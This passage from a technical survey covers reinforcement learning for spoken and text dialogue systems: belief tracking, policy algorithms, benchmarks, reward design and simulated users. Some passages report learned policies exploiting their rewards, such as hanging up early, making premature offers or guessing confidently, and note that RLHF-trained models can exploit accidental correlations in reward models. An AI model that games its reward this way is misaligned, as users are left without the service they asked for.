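Thomson and Young first ran 5,000 simulated dialogues per manager at each of several error rates, using a score that rewarded success and penalized length. When errors were rare, all the managers did equally well. As errors increased, the learned BUDS policy came first, the hand-written BUDS policy second, and the conventional managers last. With only the first entry of each N-best list, the hand-written BUDS policy did worse than with the full list but still beat the conventional managers, so some of the gain came from the extra entries and some from combining evidence across turns.

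Thirty-six people then tried the four managers, with 108 dialogues for each and varying amounts of noise added to the speech.

| Manager | Policy | Found a suitable venue | Caller thought it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Hand-written | 65% | 78% |
| Conventional | Learned | 66% | 81% |
| BUDS | Hand-written | 84% | 84% |
| BUDS | Learned | 75% | 88% |

With hand-written policies, belief tracking raised the success rate by 19 points, about three standard errors. Learning raised the conventional manager's success rate by 1 point and lowered that of BUDS by 9 points, but either change could be due to chance. Callers rated the learned policies slightly higher, but those differences are also small.

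The transcripts suggest that the learned BUDS policy did worse because it sometimes offered a venue before the caller had stated every requirement. This did little harm in training because the simulated caller always came back with the missing details. Real callers often accepted the venue, believing it was what they had asked for. Thomson and Young call the effect of learning inconclusive, and the table supports this.

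Results from Young's photo app also suggest that the tracker matters. A policy he trained at a 30% error rate was too cautious when errors were rare, and wasted turns by doing nothing. When he kept the policy but updated the tracker's model of the errors to match the true rate, performance recovered at low error rates and improved at high ones.

### Live callers in Pittsburgh

The 2010 Spoken Dialog Challenge tested these systems on the public. Let's Go, a telephone service run by Carnegie Mellon, had since 2005 given Pittsburgh residents bus times during the hours when the transit authority's call centre was closed. *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, by Black, Burger and colleagues, reports that four teams, including Carnegie Mellon, supplied systems for the same job. Speech researchers first called all four systems with set tasks. The three most stable then took turns answering the service's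 public calls, two days at a time, in July and August 2010.

Black and colleagues do not say which team built which system, but one set of results matches those the Cambridge team published for its own entry. Young and colleagues identify two of the three live systems as POMDP-based, which leaves AT&T as the builder of the other POMDP-based system.

| System | Completed, researchers | Completed, live callers | Word errors, researchers | Word errors, live callers |
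|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon (hand-coded) | 64.9% | 60.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Cambridge (belief tracking) | 89.4% | 64.6% | 27.9% | 42.5% |
| AT&T (belief tracking) | 74.6% | 71.9% | 27.5% | 35.7% |

Cambridge had by far the best results with researchers, but with live callers its lead over the hand-coded system shrank to 4 points, which could be due to chance. AT&T's 12-point lead is too large to be due to chance. Much of the difference comes from speech recognition. Cambridge let callers say anything at any time, whereas AT&T asked for one item at a time, which Black and colleagues think probably helped its recogniser with real callers.

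The benefit of belief tracking is harder to judge. Young and colleagues plot success against word errors and find that both belief-tracking systems performed better when errors were frequent, while the hand-coded system was slightly better when they were rare. Black and colleagues stress that, in the same calls, the relationship between success and word errors was similar for all three systems. The systems also had different recognisers and prompts, so the trial is only modest evidence for tracking.

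Neither belief-tracking system in the Spoken Dialogue Challenge had a learned policy, so their results provide no evidence about reinforcement learning. Thomson, Yu and colleagues, in *Bayesian Dialogue System for the Let's Go Spoken Dialogue Challenge*, state that Cambridge used a hand-written policy throughout and hoped to try a learned one later. Williams, Arizmendi and Conkie (2010), in *Demonstration of AT&T "Let's Go"*, describe a conventional program of about 25 dialogue states. AT&T's engineers designed it after listening to about 100 earlier calls and set its thresholds for rejecting and confirming by hand. The program compared probabilities from the belief state with those thresholds.

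### From belief states to transcripts

HIS and BUDS model how a user's goal leads to an utterance and how the utterance leads to the recogniser's output, then use that output to infer the goal. Later trackers used neural networks to predict the goal directly from the conversation. van Niekerk, Malinin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Uncertainty Measures in Neural Belief Tracking* that this direct approach copes better when users change their minds, and that the older models did not scale to conversations covering several tasks.

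But the neural trackers largely failed to represent uncertainty. On MultiWOZ, a standard collection of conversations about topics such as hotels and trains, the best trackers got the user's full goal right in only about 60% of turns, and they assigned full probability to their wrong answers. Large networks trained on limited data tend to put all the probability on one outcome, so dialogue managers were again acting on a single best guess.

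To recover the uncertainty, van Niekerk and colleagues trained several trackers and measured how much they disagreed. If every tracker gives Chinese and Indian equal odds, the request is probably ambiguous. If half put all the probability on Chinese and half on Indian, the average is the same, but the disagreement shows that the trackers have not learned to handle this kind of input. The researchers compressed the trackers into one network that kept both measures of uncertainty, and passed these to the policy along with the predicted goal. The resulting policies did better with simulated users and with people.

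A large language model usually conditions on the transcript instead of using a separate tracker. In principle this loses no information, because a belief state is itself computed from the system's past actions and observations. In a voice system, though, a transcript that holds only the recogniser's top guess omits the alternatives. Typed requests avoid recognition errors but can still be ambiguous.

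RLHF does not handle that ambiguity the way a POMDP does. It usually scores each reply on its own, so a clarifying question gets no credit for the better answer that follows. If annotators prefer a confident guess to a question, training pushes the model towards guessing, even where asking would serve the user better.

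## Policy learning algorithms and how many dialogues they need

Thomson and Young trained their BUDS policy on 250,000 simulated dialogues, but the people who tested it and its rivals produced only 432. Much of the later work on algorithms tried to bring the number of dialogues needed for training closer to the number people could provide.

### Counting and climbing

Grid-based Monte Carlo control uses a set of representative belief summaries, called grid points, and maps each belief it encounters to the nearest grid point. For each grid point, it averages the returns that followed each action.

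Young and colleagues report that a system with five summary features and ten actions needs 750 to 1,000 grid points and around 100,000 simulated dialogues. With 1,000 points and ten actions, the system has to estimate 10,000 average returns. If a dialogue has about six turns, 100,000 dialogues provide about 60 returns for each estimate, and fewer for rare situations. A return recorded at one grid point does not affect the estimate at the next, even if the two beliefs are almost the same. A coarser grid would need fewer dialogues, but it would merge situations that call for different actions.

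Natural actor-critic, the method behind the learned BUDS policy, has no grid. Like REINFORCE, it adjusts the policy's weights θ directly. Plain gradient methods often get stuck on plateaus, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the reward. The natural gradient avoids this by measuring a step by how much it changes the action probabilities instead of the weights. Gašić and colleagues describe a cheap way to compute it. For each dialogue n in a batch, they approximate the return as

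$$R_n \approx w \cdot \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t^n \mid b_t^n;\theta) + C$$

and find the w and C that fit the whole batch best. The fitted w is the natural gradient, so the program moves θ a small step in that direction and collects another batch.

Young and colleagues estimate that this method also needs around 100,000 dialogues, and it can need many more. In one experiment, Gašić and colleagues trained 881 weights over 120 rounds of 32,000 simulated dialogues, or about 3.8 million in all. The trained policy did much better than a hand-written one, with a mean reward of 7.35 compared with −1.96 at a 35% error rate.

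Least-squares policy iteration can learn from a fixed set of recorded dialogues. It approximates Q as a weighted sum of features, finds the weights that best fit all the recorded turns, switches to the policy those Q-values favour, and refits the weights on the same data. The computation grows with the cube of the number of features, so the feature set has to stay small.

NJFun's volunteers made about six calls each. At that rate, 100,000 dialogues would take more than 16,000 volunteers, and the first ones would talk to a system that acted almost at random.

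### Gaussian-process SARSA

Gaussian-process SARSA (GP-SARSA) needs fewer dialogues because it uses each one to update its estimates for similar situations. SARSA stands for state, action, reward, state, action, the sequence the algorithm learns from. Gašić and colleagues at Cambridge adapted GP-SARSA to dialogue.

Before training, the algorithm assumes a prior in which every Q(b, a) is an unknown number with a normal distribution, typically with a mean of 0 and a large variance. A kernel function, k, specifies how strongly the Q-values of any two belief-action pairs vary together. If the kernel gives similar beliefs a high covariance, a good result at one raises the estimate at the other.

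Suppose the system has taken one action, x₁, and received a return G₁. For any belief-action pair x, the updated distribution, or posterior, has this mean and variance:

$$\bar Q(x) = \frac{k(x,x_1)}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2}\,G_1, \qquad \mathrm{var}(x) = k(x,x) - \frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2}$$

Here σ² is the amount of noise the algorithm expects in a return. In an invented example, the prior mean is 0, the prior variance is 100 and σ² is 25. The system offers a restaurant when its belief in the caller's choice of food is 0.8, and gets a return of 14. If the kernel sets the covariance between that event and offering at 0.7 to 90, the estimate for offering at 0.7 rises to 10.1 and its variance falls to 35. The estimate for offering at a belief of 0.2, with a covariance of only 2, hardly changes. A common kernel assigns zero covariance to different actions, so the estimate and variance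 for confirming at 0.7 do not change.

With more data, these fractions become matrices, and the algorithm treats each turn's reward as a noisy measurement of the difference between one Q-value and the next.

The variance also guides exploration. An ε-greedy policy wastes some of its random actions on options already known to be bad. GP-SARSA can instead explore the action with the largest variance, or draw one value from each action's distribution and take the action with the highest draw. In the example, the second method would choose to confirm at 0.7 about one time in five, and that share would change as evidence came in. Gašić and colleagues found that the two methods learned at similar speeds, but that rewards during training varied much less with random draws, which makes the second method safer for callers.

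GP-SARSA was first tested on a toy voice-mail system for saving or deleting messages. With the best of four kernels, it came close to the optimal policy in 400 dialogues. With a simple polynomial kernel, it learned no faster than Monte Carlo control for the first 300, so the gain depended on the choice of kernel. On a Cambridge tourist system with more than 400 venues, GP-SARSA was well ahead of Monte Carlo control over the first 400 dialogues, although both eventually reached the same performance. Gašić and Young (2014), in *Gaussian Processes for POMDP-Based Dialogue Manager Optimization*, report an order-of-magnitude gain in learning speed, enough to train a policy directly with people.

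Gašić, Henderson and colleagues later used the kernel to train on BUDS's beliefs without first reducing them to a hand-made summary (*Policy Optimisation of POMDP-based Dialogue Systems without State Space Compression*). Gašić, Mrkšić and colleagues (2016) reused dialogues across tasks by pooling hotel and restaurant conversations to train a general policy, which then served as the prior for a specialised one (*Dialogue manager domain adaptation using Gaussian process reinforcement learning*). Comparing beliefs from different domains with the kernel requires pairing up their slots, so "food" might correspond to "dogs allowed".

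The drawback is that an exact update takes time proportional to the cube of the number of turns seen so far, so working systems keep a small set of representative turns.

### Neural networks

A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the grid with a neural network that takes in the belief state and outputs a Q-value for each action. Training moves the Q-value of the action taken towards the reward plus the highest Q-value at the next turn, as in the Bellman equation. The program stores past turns in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it, so one turn can contribute to many updates. DQN is prone to instability because a tiny change in the estimates can change which action has the highest Q-value.

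Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) alongside an estimate of how good each state is (the critic). The critic's estimate replaces the baseline in REINFORCE, which makes the updates less noisy. *Sample efficient deep reinforcement learning for dialogue systems with large action spaces* (Weisz, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2018) applied ACER (actor-critic with experience replay). The replayed turns come from older versions of the policy, so ACER applies the usual off-policy correction, but turn by turn. It caps the correction to stop a few turns from dominating, then adjusts for the cap.

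ACER also limits how far, in KL divergence, an update can move the policy from a running average of its recent versions. This steadies learning but, unlike the KL penalty in RLHF, still lets the policy move far from its starting point over many updates.

Replaying past dialogues can reduce the number of new ones needed, but only up to a point. Weisz and colleagues got good results with one training step per new dialogue and poor results with ten. Training failed completely with 30 or 50.

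With 15 summary actions, ACER needed about as many dialogues as GP-SARSA and far fewer than other neural methods. Weisz and colleagues then replaced the summary actions with 1,035 full actions, most of them different combinations of facts to give about a restaurant. To make learning feasible, the network chose the type of action and the facts separately, then multiplied the two probabilities. GP-SARSA, with a kernel that accounted for similarity between combinations, needed fewer dialogues than ACER, but its run took 8.63 days of computing compared with 6.45 hours. In a trial of about 900 dialogues with people, two ACER policies and one GP-SARSA policy each succeeded 89% to 90% of the time.

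A supervised warm start also reduces the number of dialogues needed. The network first learns to copy recorded conversations, then improves through reinforcement learning. *End-to-End Optimization of Task-Oriented Dialogue Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Tür and colleagues, 2017) combined the two in a neural system that also tracked the state and queried the database. Levin and colleagues had rejected copying because a copied policy has no guidance once it strays from the recordings. This matters less when copying is only the first stage, since reinforcement learning can repair the policy afterwards. Weisz and colleagues mention an earlier actor-critic system with a warm start that beat GP-SARSA when there were no recognition errors, though that version of GP-SARSA did not use its uncertainty estimates.

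Deep Dyna-Q, which Baolin Peng and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds planning with a learned model of the user. Each real conversation trains both a Q-network and a second network, the world model, which learns to predict the user's next act, the reward and whether the dialogue ends. The world model then generates more dialogues to train the Q-network. NJFun's designers had done something similar when they estimated an MDP from 311 calls and solved it. In both cases, how many real dialogues this saves depends on the model's accuracy, which is lowest early in training, when there are few real dialogues to learn from.

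### The PyDial benchmark

Researchers had mostly tested their algorithms on one or a few tasks of their own, so results were hard to compare. Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues used the open-source toolkit PyDial to build 18 simulated tasks for *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (2017). The tasks covered restaurants in Cambridge (three slots), restaurants in San Francisco (six) and laptops (eleven), each under six conditions that varied the error rate from 0% to 30%, how much information the simulated user volunteered, and whether rules blocked unsuitable actions. The table gives average success rates after 4,000 training dialogues. A2C is a simpler actor-critic method, and eNAC is a neural version of natural actor-critic.

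| Policy | Cambridge | San Francisco | Laptops | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP-SARSA | 94.4% | 81.7% | 66.1% | 80.7% |
| eNAC | 87.6% | 74.5% | 69.4% | 77.2% |
| DQN | 91.3% | 66.3% | 61.0% | 72.9% |
| A2C | 72.8% | 38.2% | 34.9% | 48.6% |
| Hand-written | 96.5% | 90.8% | 89.1% | 92.1% |

The hand-written policy, which needed no training dialogues, had the highest success rate in 17 tasks and tied with GP-SARSA in the remaining one. On reward, which also counts the length of the dialogue, learned policies beat it in three tasks, all in the smallest domain with simulated recognition errors. The hand-written policy's lead grew with the number of slots, although hand-written rules were expected not to scale. Casanueva and colleagues also found the neural methods very sensitive to their settings. Longer training did not always help, and eNAC had got worse on some tasks after 10,000 dialogues.

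### Action masks

Action masks are rules that block unsuitable actions. In PyDial, for example, the policy cannot confirm the type of food while the system has no value for that slot. A mask sets the probability of a blocked action to zero, so the algorithm does not need dialogues to learn to avoid it. The following success rates are for the laptop task without recognition errors.

| Policy | Masks on | Masks off |
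|---|---|---|
| eNAC | 91.4% | 55.1% |
| GP-SARSA | 89.1% | 82.3% |
| DQN | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| A2C | 57.1% | 26.8% |

Without masks, eNAC scored 36 points lower and fell from first to third. That drop was slightly larger than the gap between the best and worst algorithms with masks on. DQN improved without masks here, and in San Francisco its success rate rose from 65% to 84%, probably because DQN is unstable. Comparing a masked algorithm with an unmasked one would therefore confuse the effect of the designer's masks with the effect of the algorithm.

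Masks can also enforce business rules, such as asking for a password before transferring money. As with NJFun's restricted choices, the designer risks blocking the best action.

Better algorithms later reduced the need for masks. In *What Does the User Want?*, Geishauser, Hu and colleagues (2021) introduced FeudalGain, which trained one policy to ask questions and another to choose all other actions. The questioning policy earned +1 when a question changed the system's belief about a slot by more than a set amount, and −1 otherwise, so it got feedback at once instead of at the end of the dialogue. After 4,000 dialogues, FeudalGain earned a higher reward than the hand-written policy in 16 of the 18 tasks. Removing the masks lowered success by 6 to 13 points after 400 dialogues, but made little difference after 4,000 when there were no recognition errors.

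Geishauser and colleagues also had people test policies trained on 200 simulated dialogues. Users judged 71% of conversations with FeudalGain successful, against 43% for a version without the extra reward. The two had been much closer in simulation, with average rewards of 12.9 and 11.7.

### Starting from a language model

A pretrained language model can already ask a sensible question before reinforcement learning begins, so training doesn't need to use samples to teach the basics of conversation. In the RLHF formulation of *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* (2025), each reply the model generates is a complete episode, and the reward model scores it without a person. Developers can therefore generate as many episodes as their computers allow, while the human effort goes into the judgements that train the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) trained their reward model on rankings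 of answers to about 33,000 prompts. That is far more human input than GP-SARSA needed for a tourist guide, but the prompts covered requests of almost any kind.

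## Success bonuses, turn penalties and the policies they produce

Faster algorithms such as GP-SARSA still learn whichever policy earns the most reward, so they learn a bad policy if the designer scores dialogues badly. In 2000, Levin and colleagues illustrated how the policy depends on the reward, using a problem small enough to solve by hand.

### A form with two fields

A system has to fill in a date, which consists of a day and a month. It can ask one open question ("Which date?"), ask two narrow ones ("Which day?" and "Which month?"), or close the dialogue and submit the form as it stands. The cost to minimise is

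$$C = W_i N_i + W_e N_e + W_f N_f$$

N_i is the number of interactions, including the goodbye, N_e is the number of wrong values on the form, and N_f is the number of empty fields. The recogniser gets each value wrong with probability p₁ after the open question and p₂ after a narrow one. Narrow questions allow fewer possible replies, so p₂ is normally smaller.

| Strategy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
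| Close at once | W_i + 2W_f |
| One open question, then close | 2W_i + 2p₁W_e |
| Two narrow questions, then close | 3W_i + 2p₂W_e |

In the MIT lecture slides *Dialogue Systems*, Barzilay (2004) derives two thresholds from these costs. Two narrow questions beat the open one when p₁ − p₂ > W_i / 2W_e, that is, when the drop in errors outweighs the extra turn. Closing at once beats the two narrow questions when p₂ > (W_f − W_i) / W_e. To be the best choice overall, it must also beat the open question, which requires p₁ > (2W_f − W_i) / 2W_e.

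Suppose W_i is 1, W_e is 10 and W_f is 5, so a wrong value is twice as bad as a missing one. Closing at once then gives a total penalty of 11, however good the recogniser is. If p₁ is 0.2 and p₂ is 0.1, the total penalty is 6 for the open question and 5 for the narrow questions, so the best policy is to ask for the day and then the month. On a noisy line where p₁ is 0.5 and p₂ is 0.45, the total penalty is 12 for both the open question and the narrow questions, so the best policy is to close at once.

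The learner in the air-travel experiment also hung up at first, but it stopped once it found a better policy. On this noisy line, no better policy exists. When the recogniser is wrong half the time, a value carries an average penalty of 5, the same as an empty field, and the system has also used up turns to get it. If the designer raises the empty-field penalty W_f from 5 to 6, closing at once carries a total penalty of 13 and the system goes back to asking. Few designers would expect such a small change to determine whether callers on bad lines get any service.

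### Twenty points for success

Later researchers mostly used the reward from the restaurant example, +20 for a successful dialogue and −1 for each turn. Young and colleagues explain that success and length are typically the best predictors of callers' satisfaction. The turn penalty is based on the assumption that a shorter dialogue is better, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning for On-line Dialogue State Tracking* (2020) states explicitly.

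With a bonus of 20 for success and a penalty of 1 per turn, continuing a dialogue is worthwhile only if the extra turns each raise the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points on average. Suppose a call is failing, and five more turns would give it a 20% chance of success. The expected bonus is 4 and the penalty is 5, so the best policy ends the call. Callers whose speech is often misrecognised need more turns for the same gain, so the policy gives up on them sooner. The calculation also assumes that the system can tell whether a dialogue succeeded, which is often unclear with real callers.

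Some researchers penalized turns less. In *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access* (2016), a system called KB-InfoBot searched a database for an entry the user had in mind. It received −0.1 per turn, −1 for failure and up to 2 for success, depending on how high the right entry came in its list of results. A perfect result earned 3 points more than a failure, which equals the penalty for 30 turns, so an extra turn was worthwhile if it raised the chance of a perfect result instead of a failure by more than about 3 percentage points. Moving the right entry up one place in the list offset the penalty for four turns.

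### Which bad policies appeared

The evidence that such rewards produce bad policies is strongest for early closing, which the air-travel learner did in simulation and which the two-field form shows can be optimal. Thomson and Young's learned BUDS policy also sometimes made premature offers, proposing a venue before the caller had stated every requirement. Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a success bonus that is too small leads to such offers. If the bonus is too large, the learner ignores irritating behaviour, such as repeating itself, as long as the dialogue succeeds in the end.

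There is less evidence that learning produces needless repetition and confirmation. Ultes and colleagues mention repetition as a risk, but their experiments measured only success and length. Walker cites studies in which making callers confirm every utterance significantly lowered satisfaction without necessarily raising task completion. But designers had chosen that policy, so the studies are not evidence that a system would learn it.

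*Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems* (2018) tested a reward that subtracted points when the system repeated itself or the simulated user interrupted. After about 5,000 simulated dialogues, the success rate was 60%, compared with 55% under the ordinary reward. After 10,000, it was 94.3%, compared with 92.4%. The penalties discouraged wasted turns early in training, though they did not measure success.

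### Tuning the bonus

Ultes and colleagues also looked for a better ratio than 20 to 1. Training a separate policy for every candidate ratio would take too many dialogues, so they gave GP-SARSA the weights on success and length as an extra input. Each training dialogue used randomly chosen weights, and the algorithm learned the value of each action given the belief and the weights. One policy trained on 3,000 simulated dialogues could then be run at nine different ratios, while training nine separate policies would have taken 9,000 dialogues in total.

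In each task, the success rate rose with the weight on success and then levelled off. The researchers hand-picked a weight near the start of the plateau, kept the turn penalty at −1, and trained new policies for 4,000 dialogues.

| Task | Success, bonus of 20 | Turns, bonus of 20 | Tuned bonus | Success, tuned bonus | Turns, tuned bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 88.8% | 6.4 | 14 | 86.2% | 6.3 |
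| Cambridge hotels | 75.1% | 8.1 | 30 | 79.8% | 8.2 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 62.4% | 8.5 | 47 | 65.7% | 9.1 |
| San Francisco hotels | 66.7% | 8.0 | 30 | 69.4% | 8.0 |
| Televisions | 75.7% | 7.4 | 30 | 80.5% | 7.4 |
| Laptops | 44.6% | 7.5 | 47 | 54.6% | 8.7 |

Success improved in every task except Cambridge restaurants, where the selection method picked too small a bonus. In all five tasks that improved, the tuned policy also scored higher on the original reward, which it had not trained on. In the laptop task, for example, success rose by 10 percentage points and dialogues grew by 1.2 turns, which adds 2.0 to the original reward and subtracts 1.2. The policies trained with the original bonus of 20 were therefore not the best ones for that bonus, and the larger bonus seems to have helped mainly by making learning easier.

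### Fitting the reward to satisfaction

A designer can estimate the weights from callers' ratings instead of choosing them. PARADISE, an evaluation method that Walker and three colleagues published in 1997, does this with linear regression. People use the system and rate it, the system logs measures such as the number of turns, and the regression finds the weighted sum of measures that best predicts the ratings.

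For ELVIS, the email reader, 73 people made three calls each and answered a survey after every call. Walker added up each caller's answers to give a satisfaction score and obtained this formula, in which every measure has been rescaled so that the weights are comparable:

$$\text{Performance} = 0.27\,\text{Comp} + 0.54\,\text{MRS} - 0.09\,\text{BargeIn\%} + 0.15\,\text{Rejection\%}$$

Comp records whether the caller believed the task was complete. MRS, the mean recognition score, measures how much of the caller's speech the system understood. The other two terms measure how often callers interrupted the system and how often it told them it had not understood. The formula accounted for 39% of the variation in satisfaction, and about as much on calls not used in the regression. Walker used its value as the reward at the end of each dialogue.

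Walker notes that rewarding completion alone would have shown no difference between ELVIS's strategies, because callers could finish the tasks with any of them. With the fitted reward, the learned policy was to tell callers what they could say at each step. This gave a recognition score of 0.88 in training, compared with 0.72 when callers took the lead.

The formula has no term for length, although the regression could have included one. In the test calls, average satisfaction rose from 27.5 to 31.7 on a scale from 8 to 40 (p = 0.047), even though the system took 29 turns per call instead of 23. Completion rose from 85% to 94%. Under the standard +20/−1 reward, the higher completion rate adds 1.8 points and the extra turns subtract 6, so the policy that callers preferred would have scored lower than the old one. The test had only six callers, but it is a reason to doubt that shorter calls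 are always better.

The positive weight on rejections is harmless when the formula only predicts satisfaction, but as part of a reward it gives the policy credit for telling callers it did not understand them. Among calls with the same recognition score, callers were slightly happier when the system had rejected more of their speech, perhaps because a rejection bothered them less than a wrong action. ELVIS could not learn to reject more speech because Walker had fixed the rules for rejecting it. A language model trained with RLHF has far more freedom to exploit an accidental correlation in its reward model.

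Questionnaires are also impractical in a public service. In *On the Applicability of a User Satisfaction-based Reward for Dialogue Policy Learning*, Ultes, Miehle and Minker replaced them with a measure called interaction quality. Experts rate recorded calls turn by turn from 1 to 5, and a classifier learns to predict their ratings from data the system records. The reward was −1 per turn, plus 20 if the predicted rating at the end of the call was at least 4.

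They tested this reward on a simulated version of the Pittsburgh bus service. After 1,000 dialogues, its policies succeeded in 56% of calls and had an average predicted rating of 2.0, compared with 45% and 1.5 for policies trained on task success. Both differences are within the margins of error, and the same classifier provided the reward and predicted the ratings. With an average rating of 2.0, at most a third of calls can have earned the bonus. The method is close to RLHF, although the classifier worked from logged measures instead of the text.

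### Giving credit earlier without changing the goal

PARADISE and interaction quality change what the policy aims for. Reward shaping instead gives credit earlier in the dialogue, because a single +20 at the end carries little information about which turns earned it. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state a number Φ(s), a guess at how promising the state is, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each turn. Over a dialogue of T turns, all the terms cancel except the first and last:

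$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The designer sets Φ to zero when the dialogue ends, which leaves only −Φ(s₀), the same amount whatever the system did. By the same reasoning, the Q-value of every action in state s falls by Φ(s), so the best action does not change. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the general proof in 1999.

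A restaurant system that earns a plain bonus of 5 whenever it fills a slot can clear the food slot, ask again, and collect the bonus repeatedly. If the shaping reward instead comes from a potential Φ equal to 5 times the number of filled slots, and γ is 1, clearing a slot subtracts 5 and refilling it adds 5, so repeating the cycle earns nothing. FeudalGain gave its questioning policy +1 for an informative question and −1 for an uninformative one. These rewards do not cancel in this way, so they could in principle favour asking too much.

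The guarantee also means that shaping cannot repair a bad reward. If hanging up is the best policy under the original reward, it is still the best policy after shaping.

### Charging language models for questions

When a request is ambiguous, a language model faces much the same choice as the restaurant system, which is whether to answer now or spend a turn on a question. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model with this reward:

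$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha \times (\text{questions asked}) - \beta \times (\text{words in the answer})$$

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100. Asking a clarifying question is worthwhile if it raises expected accuracy by more than α, which is the old break-even rule in different units. One test question asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. If the two are equally likely and an answer scores either 100 or 0, a guess scores 50 on average, and asking is better whenever α is below 50. The model can also answer for both teams, which makes the answer longer but avoids an extra turn.

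A lucky guess would score well and look like a good decision, so Berant and colleagues averaged the reward for each sequence of actions over all the possible meanings. They then trained the model on conversations that followed the best sequence. They also put α and β in the model's input and varied them, so a single model learned to ask when the penalty for questions was low and to guess when both penalties were high. It adapted even to penalties not used in training, whereas models that only received the penalties in a prompt did not.

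The 2017 reward-balancing work had already made the weights an input and suggested adjusting them for each user. Berant and colleagues took their cost terms from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for effective communication, so they seem to have reached the same trade-off from a different starting point.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, used a reward with no such penalty to train a seven-billion-parameter model on questions about financial tables. Some questions were ambiguous, for example because they omitted the year. A second model played the user and answered any clarifying questions. In the results table, the answer score measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1.

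| Method | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| Prompt that always asks first | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
| Reward for correct answers | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Same, plus reward for informative questions | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Same, plus bonus for asking at the right time | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three rewards | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

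With a reward for correct answers alone, the model answered more than 90% of ambiguous questions immediately. The telephone systems also ended conversations early, but probably for a different reason, since this reward did not penalize clarifying questions. The supervised model never asked them, so reinforcement learning started with few conversations in which asking could be rewarded. The fixed prompt made the model always ask, without training.

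Li and colleagues' timing bonus was +0.3 for asking a clarifying question when the original question was ambiguous, and −0.3 for failing to ask then or for asking when the original question was clear. The final model still asks for clarification on about a quarter of clear questions. Only 16% of the questions in the data set are ambiguous, so if the test questions are similar, about three in five of its clarifying questions are unnecessary. In a smaller model, the timing bonus without the reward for informative questions produced about as many clarifying questions, but the answers that followed scored close to zero.

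Li and colleagues also report that the model sometimes wrote a clarifying question and then a plausible reply to it, without waiting for the user. A policy over dialogue acts could not fail this way. It is also harder to notice when a language model stops too early. A caller knows that the call failed if the system hangs up, but a guess about the wrong year looks like a finished answer.

A question can also save turns, as the confirmation did in the restaurant example. *SpeakRL* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a model to ask for clarification on MultiWOZ, with another language model judging the questions. Success rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and dialogues became shorter.

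Other researchers limit questions without a fixed penalty for each one. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) discounts the final reward for every step, so the agent receives less the more it asks. Because that reward is never negative, giving up never earns more than trying, as it can with a penalty per turn. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) gives simulated robots a budget of questions. Success rose with the budget, but so did the number of questions beyond the minimum the task required.

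In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), the simulated user limits how many questions the assistant can ask. One assistant trains with a patient user who answers a fixed number of questions. Another trains with a user who may stop at a time the assistant does not know, and it is rewarded for what it could have learned by then. The hypothesis is that the second assistant will ask its most valuable questions first. The rewards for individual questions add up to the total gain in information over the dialogue, because the intermediate terms cancel as they do in potential-based shaping. The designer no longer sets a penalty for each question but has to decide how long the simulated user will wait.

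## How simulated users are built

Building a simulated user involves many decisions, including how long it will wait. At each turn, the program has to choose the user's next dialogue act based on the conversation so far, and all its acts have to be consistent with one goal. For a telephone system, it also has to supply a speech recogniser's possible interpretations of each act, usually as an N-best list with confidence scores. PyDial, the toolkit behind the 2017 benchmark, handles these two tasks separately. Its documentation (CUED Dialogue Systems Group, *Simulation*) describes one component that produces a single act and another that turns it into a list of guesses, some of them wrong. Quarteroni, González and colleagues (2010) made the same division in *Combining user intention and error modeling for statistical dialog simulators* and tested two error models with one dialogue manager.

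Most simulators produce dialogue acts instead of speech or sentences. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) point out in *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques* that this avoids having to reproduce the enormous variety of human language.

### Users without a goal

In 1997, Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed the first statistical simulator for learning dialogue policies. It was a bigram model, in which the probability of each user act depends only on the system's last act. These probabilities are estimated by counting acts in recorded dialogues, the same method NJFun's designers used for their MDP.

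Each of the simulated user's replies suits the question before it, but the replies may contradict each other. The 2006 survey gives the example of a simulated caller who is flying from New York and, one question later, wants to go to New York. Such dialogues were often long, with the caller changing goals and repeating details.

Levin and colleagues then allowed only sensible pairs of system and user acts. When the system asked for one slot, for example, the model had one probability that the caller would fill that slot and another that the caller would fill a different one. These probabilities determined how cooperative and forthcoming the caller was. But each reply depended only on the last system act, so the caller could still change destination mid-call.

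Using a longer dialogue history helps somewhat. In *Learning User Simulations for Information State Update Dialogue Systems*, Georgila, Henderson and Lemon trained models on 697 flight-booking dialogues. Some were n-grams, which predict the next act from the previous n − 1 acts, with n from 2 to 5. Another was a linear model with about 290 features describing the whole dialogue so far. They compared the models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next act, so lower is better. The best n-gram (n = 4) had a perplexity of 3.58, and the linear model had 2.08.

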